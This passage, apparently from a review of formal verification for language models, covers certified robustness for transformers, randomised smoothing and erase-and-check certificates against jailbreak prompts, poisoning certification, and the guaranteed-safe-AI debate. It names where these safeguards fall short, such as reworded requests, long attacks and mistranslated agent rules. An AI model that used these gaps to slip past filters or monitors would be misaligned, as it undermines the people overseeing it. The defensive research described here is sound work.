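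Much of the looseness comes from multiplying two quantities that both vary. Suppose x and y both equal an input t between 0 and 2, and the margin is xy − t + 1.5. The true minimum is 1.25. Two planes lie below xy over this range:

xy ≥ 0 and xy ≥ 2x + 2y − 4.

The flat plane at 0 gives a lower bound of −0.5 on the margin, and the sloping plane gives −2.5. Both bounds are negative, so both proofs fail. A mixture of three quarters of the flat plane and one quarter of the sloping plane gives xy ≥ t − 1. The t terms then cancel and the lower bound is +0.5, so the proof succeeds.

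Shi and colleagues always use the same one of the two planes. Liu, Zhang and Zhao use gradient descent to search for the best mixture of the two, much as α-CROWN searches for slopes (*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, 2026). On six-layer transformers, they certified radii up to 3.6 times as large. On one of their two datasets, the average time to find the largest radius for one problem rose from about 11 seconds to 16 minutes.

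Verifiers also need bounds on softmax, the step that turns scores into attention weights. Suppose three words have the values 1, 2 and 5, and each score can be anywhere from 0 to 1. The weighted average is lowest when the smallest values have a score of 1 and the rest have a score of 0, so a verifier only has to try each cut-off between the two groups. Here the minimum is about 2.04, reached when the values 1 and 2 have scores of 1. In *Vertex-Softmax*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) prove that no tighter bound is possible from the score ranges alone. They tested the bound on attention models for standard sets of small images.

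Liu and colleagues' certificates let only one word's vector vary, and their largest models have six layers, whereas large language models have dozens. They describe transformer verification as still "at a very early stage", and *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) likewise reports that researchers have done little work on it.

Convolutional text classifiers are easier to certify. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) presents a way to train them with a Lipschitz constant of 1 for character edits. For instance, if one edit can lower the margin by at most 2, a margin of 5 guarantees that the label will stay the same after any two edits, even though two edits are enough to reverse the meaning of many sentences.

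### Voting over altered prompts

Randomised smoothing only runs the model on many altered copies of the prompt, so it doesn't need bounds on attention. In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) use it to certify language models against synonym substitution. They filter out copies whose meaning has changed, which gives larger certified radii than earlier methods. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks* instead hides random parts of the user's request and leaves the developer's standing instructions intact.

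Smoothing can certify robustness to a few changed words much more easily than to a long attack. Suppose each copy keeps each of the user's words with a probability of 20%, and the model refuses on 95% of copies. If an attacker replaces two words, at least one of them appears in 36% of copies, so the model still refuses on at least 59%. With three replaced words, the share of affected copies rises to 49%, which could reverse the majority. With twenty, it rises to 99%. Keeping each word with a probability of only 2% would reduce that to 33%, but each copy of a 100-word request would then contain only about two words.

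These certificates cover the majority vote on a label or a refusal, not the wording of an answer. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) offers certificates for random changes that preserve a prompt's meaning. This guarantee is weaker because an attacker doesn't choose changes at random. The paper leaves long answers to future work.

### Certifying a filter in front of the model

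*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) certifies a filter that screens prompts, not the language model behind it. The procedure, erase-and-check, runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to a chosen limit. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version.

If an attacker appends 20 tokens to a harmful request and the limit is at least 20, one of the versions is the original request. The procedure therefore rejects the altered prompt whenever the filter flags the original. This holds regardless of how the filter works, so a developer could even use a frontier model as the filter.

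Kumar and colleagues certified 92% of 520 harmful requests with Llama 2 as the filter, and all 120 test requests with DistilBERT, a smaller model that they trained for the task. The DistilBERT result only shows, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below about 2.5% for requests from the same source.

A filter that flags everything would also certify 100% of harmful requests, so how a filter handles safe prompts matters too. The procedure checks more versions of each prompt when the attacker can put tokens in more places, which takes more computation and gives the filter more chances to raise a false alarm. The table shows the results for safe prompts with DistilBERT.

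| Where the attacker may add tokens | Tokens covered | Safe prompts accepted | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block, anywhere | 30 | 98.3% | 0.30 |
| Scattered | 2 | 100% | 0.32 |
| Scattered | 4 | 100% | 4.59 |
| Scattered | 6 | 99.2% | 28.11 |

The certificate is useful against gibberish suffixes because it covers every suffix up to the length limit. But it doesn't cover attacks that reword the request, and it gives no protection when the filter misses the original request.

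### Transformers with a Lipschitz bound

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, tried to build a Lipschitz bound into the language model. They rescaled attention so that it has a bound for inputs of limited size, and capped the weights after every training step. They also replaced the sum in each residual block with a weighted average to keep the bound from doubling at every layer.

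A model with 145 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound of 10 predicted the next token correctly 21.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained model. Matching the unconstrained model's accuracy raised the bound to 10^264. Dividing any realistic margin by that bound gives a certified radius of practically zero.

The true Lipschitz constant is probably much smaller than the bound. On a sample of text, the largest activation in the model with the huge bound was 160, compared with 148,480 in the unconstrained model. A tighter way of computing the bound might therefore help. But the bound would limit the effect of moving word vectors, and someone would still have to work out which changes of wording it covers. Hu and colleagues scaled Lipschitz-based certificates to more than a billion parameters, but for image classifiers without attention.

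### Guarantees for one prompt

Some newer methods give sound bounds for a language model on a fixed prompt, but the bounds don't cover changes to that prompt. *BEAVER* (2025) explores the tree of possible answers and adds up their probabilities. Suppose the correct answer to a question is "No". If the model answers "No" with probability 0.90 and "Yes" with probability 0.06, and the other 0.04 belongs to answers not yet explored, the probability of a correct answer is between 0.90 and 0.94. Exploring more answers narrows the range, though long answers have very many branches.

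*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) similarly bounds the probability of harmful output. These results come closer than a certified filter to a proof about the language model's own behaviour. However, they are not local robustness certificates, because a bound for one prompt no longer applies if a single word is added.

An attacker may change the training data instead of the prompt. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) claims to provide the first certificates against this threat for generated text, including for agents that call outside tools.

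### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want proofs of much more than stable output. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues propose combining a world model that describes how a system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) supports formal verification as one method among several but thinks its advocates claim too much. He argues that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large to verify, and that proofs that ignore rounding are irrelevant to real systems. The objection about size is fair for ordinary language models, but verifiers can allow for rounding, so the second objection is too strong.

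His more serious objection is that somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality. He cites a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove that each sequence they make is safe for humans. Biologists don't understand human biology nearly well enough to write that specification. Dickson also argued in 2024 that people can't specify or model the important properties well enough.

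Supporters can reply that some settings are much simpler than biology. Engineers can model the motion of two aircraft, and Katz and colleagues proved useful properties of collision-avoidance networks. Writing down a world model also exposes its assumptions to criticism, while the informal threat modelling that Hatfield-Dodds prefers can leave assumptions unstated. These arguments defend the framework well for narrow systems, but they don't help much with a general assistant that can act in almost any setting.

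Another reply is that a verifier can check each plan a language model proposes, without analysing its weights. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), which reviews 38 studies of this approach, finds that translations of ordinary instructions into formal rules are usually well formed but often get the meaning wrong. For example, "ask before deleting files" might become a rule requiring permission only for the first deletion. A plan that deletes a second file without asking would then pass the check. Only monitoring during operation is already in commercial use, and its guarantees cover one step or a few. In one study, blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safe completion of the whole task.

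A local robustness certificate avoids much of this dispute because it needs no world model or definition of harm. It therefore proves much less than Dalrymple and colleagues want, since a model that gives the same dangerous instructions to every nearby version of a request is locally robust. Local certificates could still supply one step in a larger proof, for example by showing that slight camera noise can't change the sign reading that a car's planner depends on.
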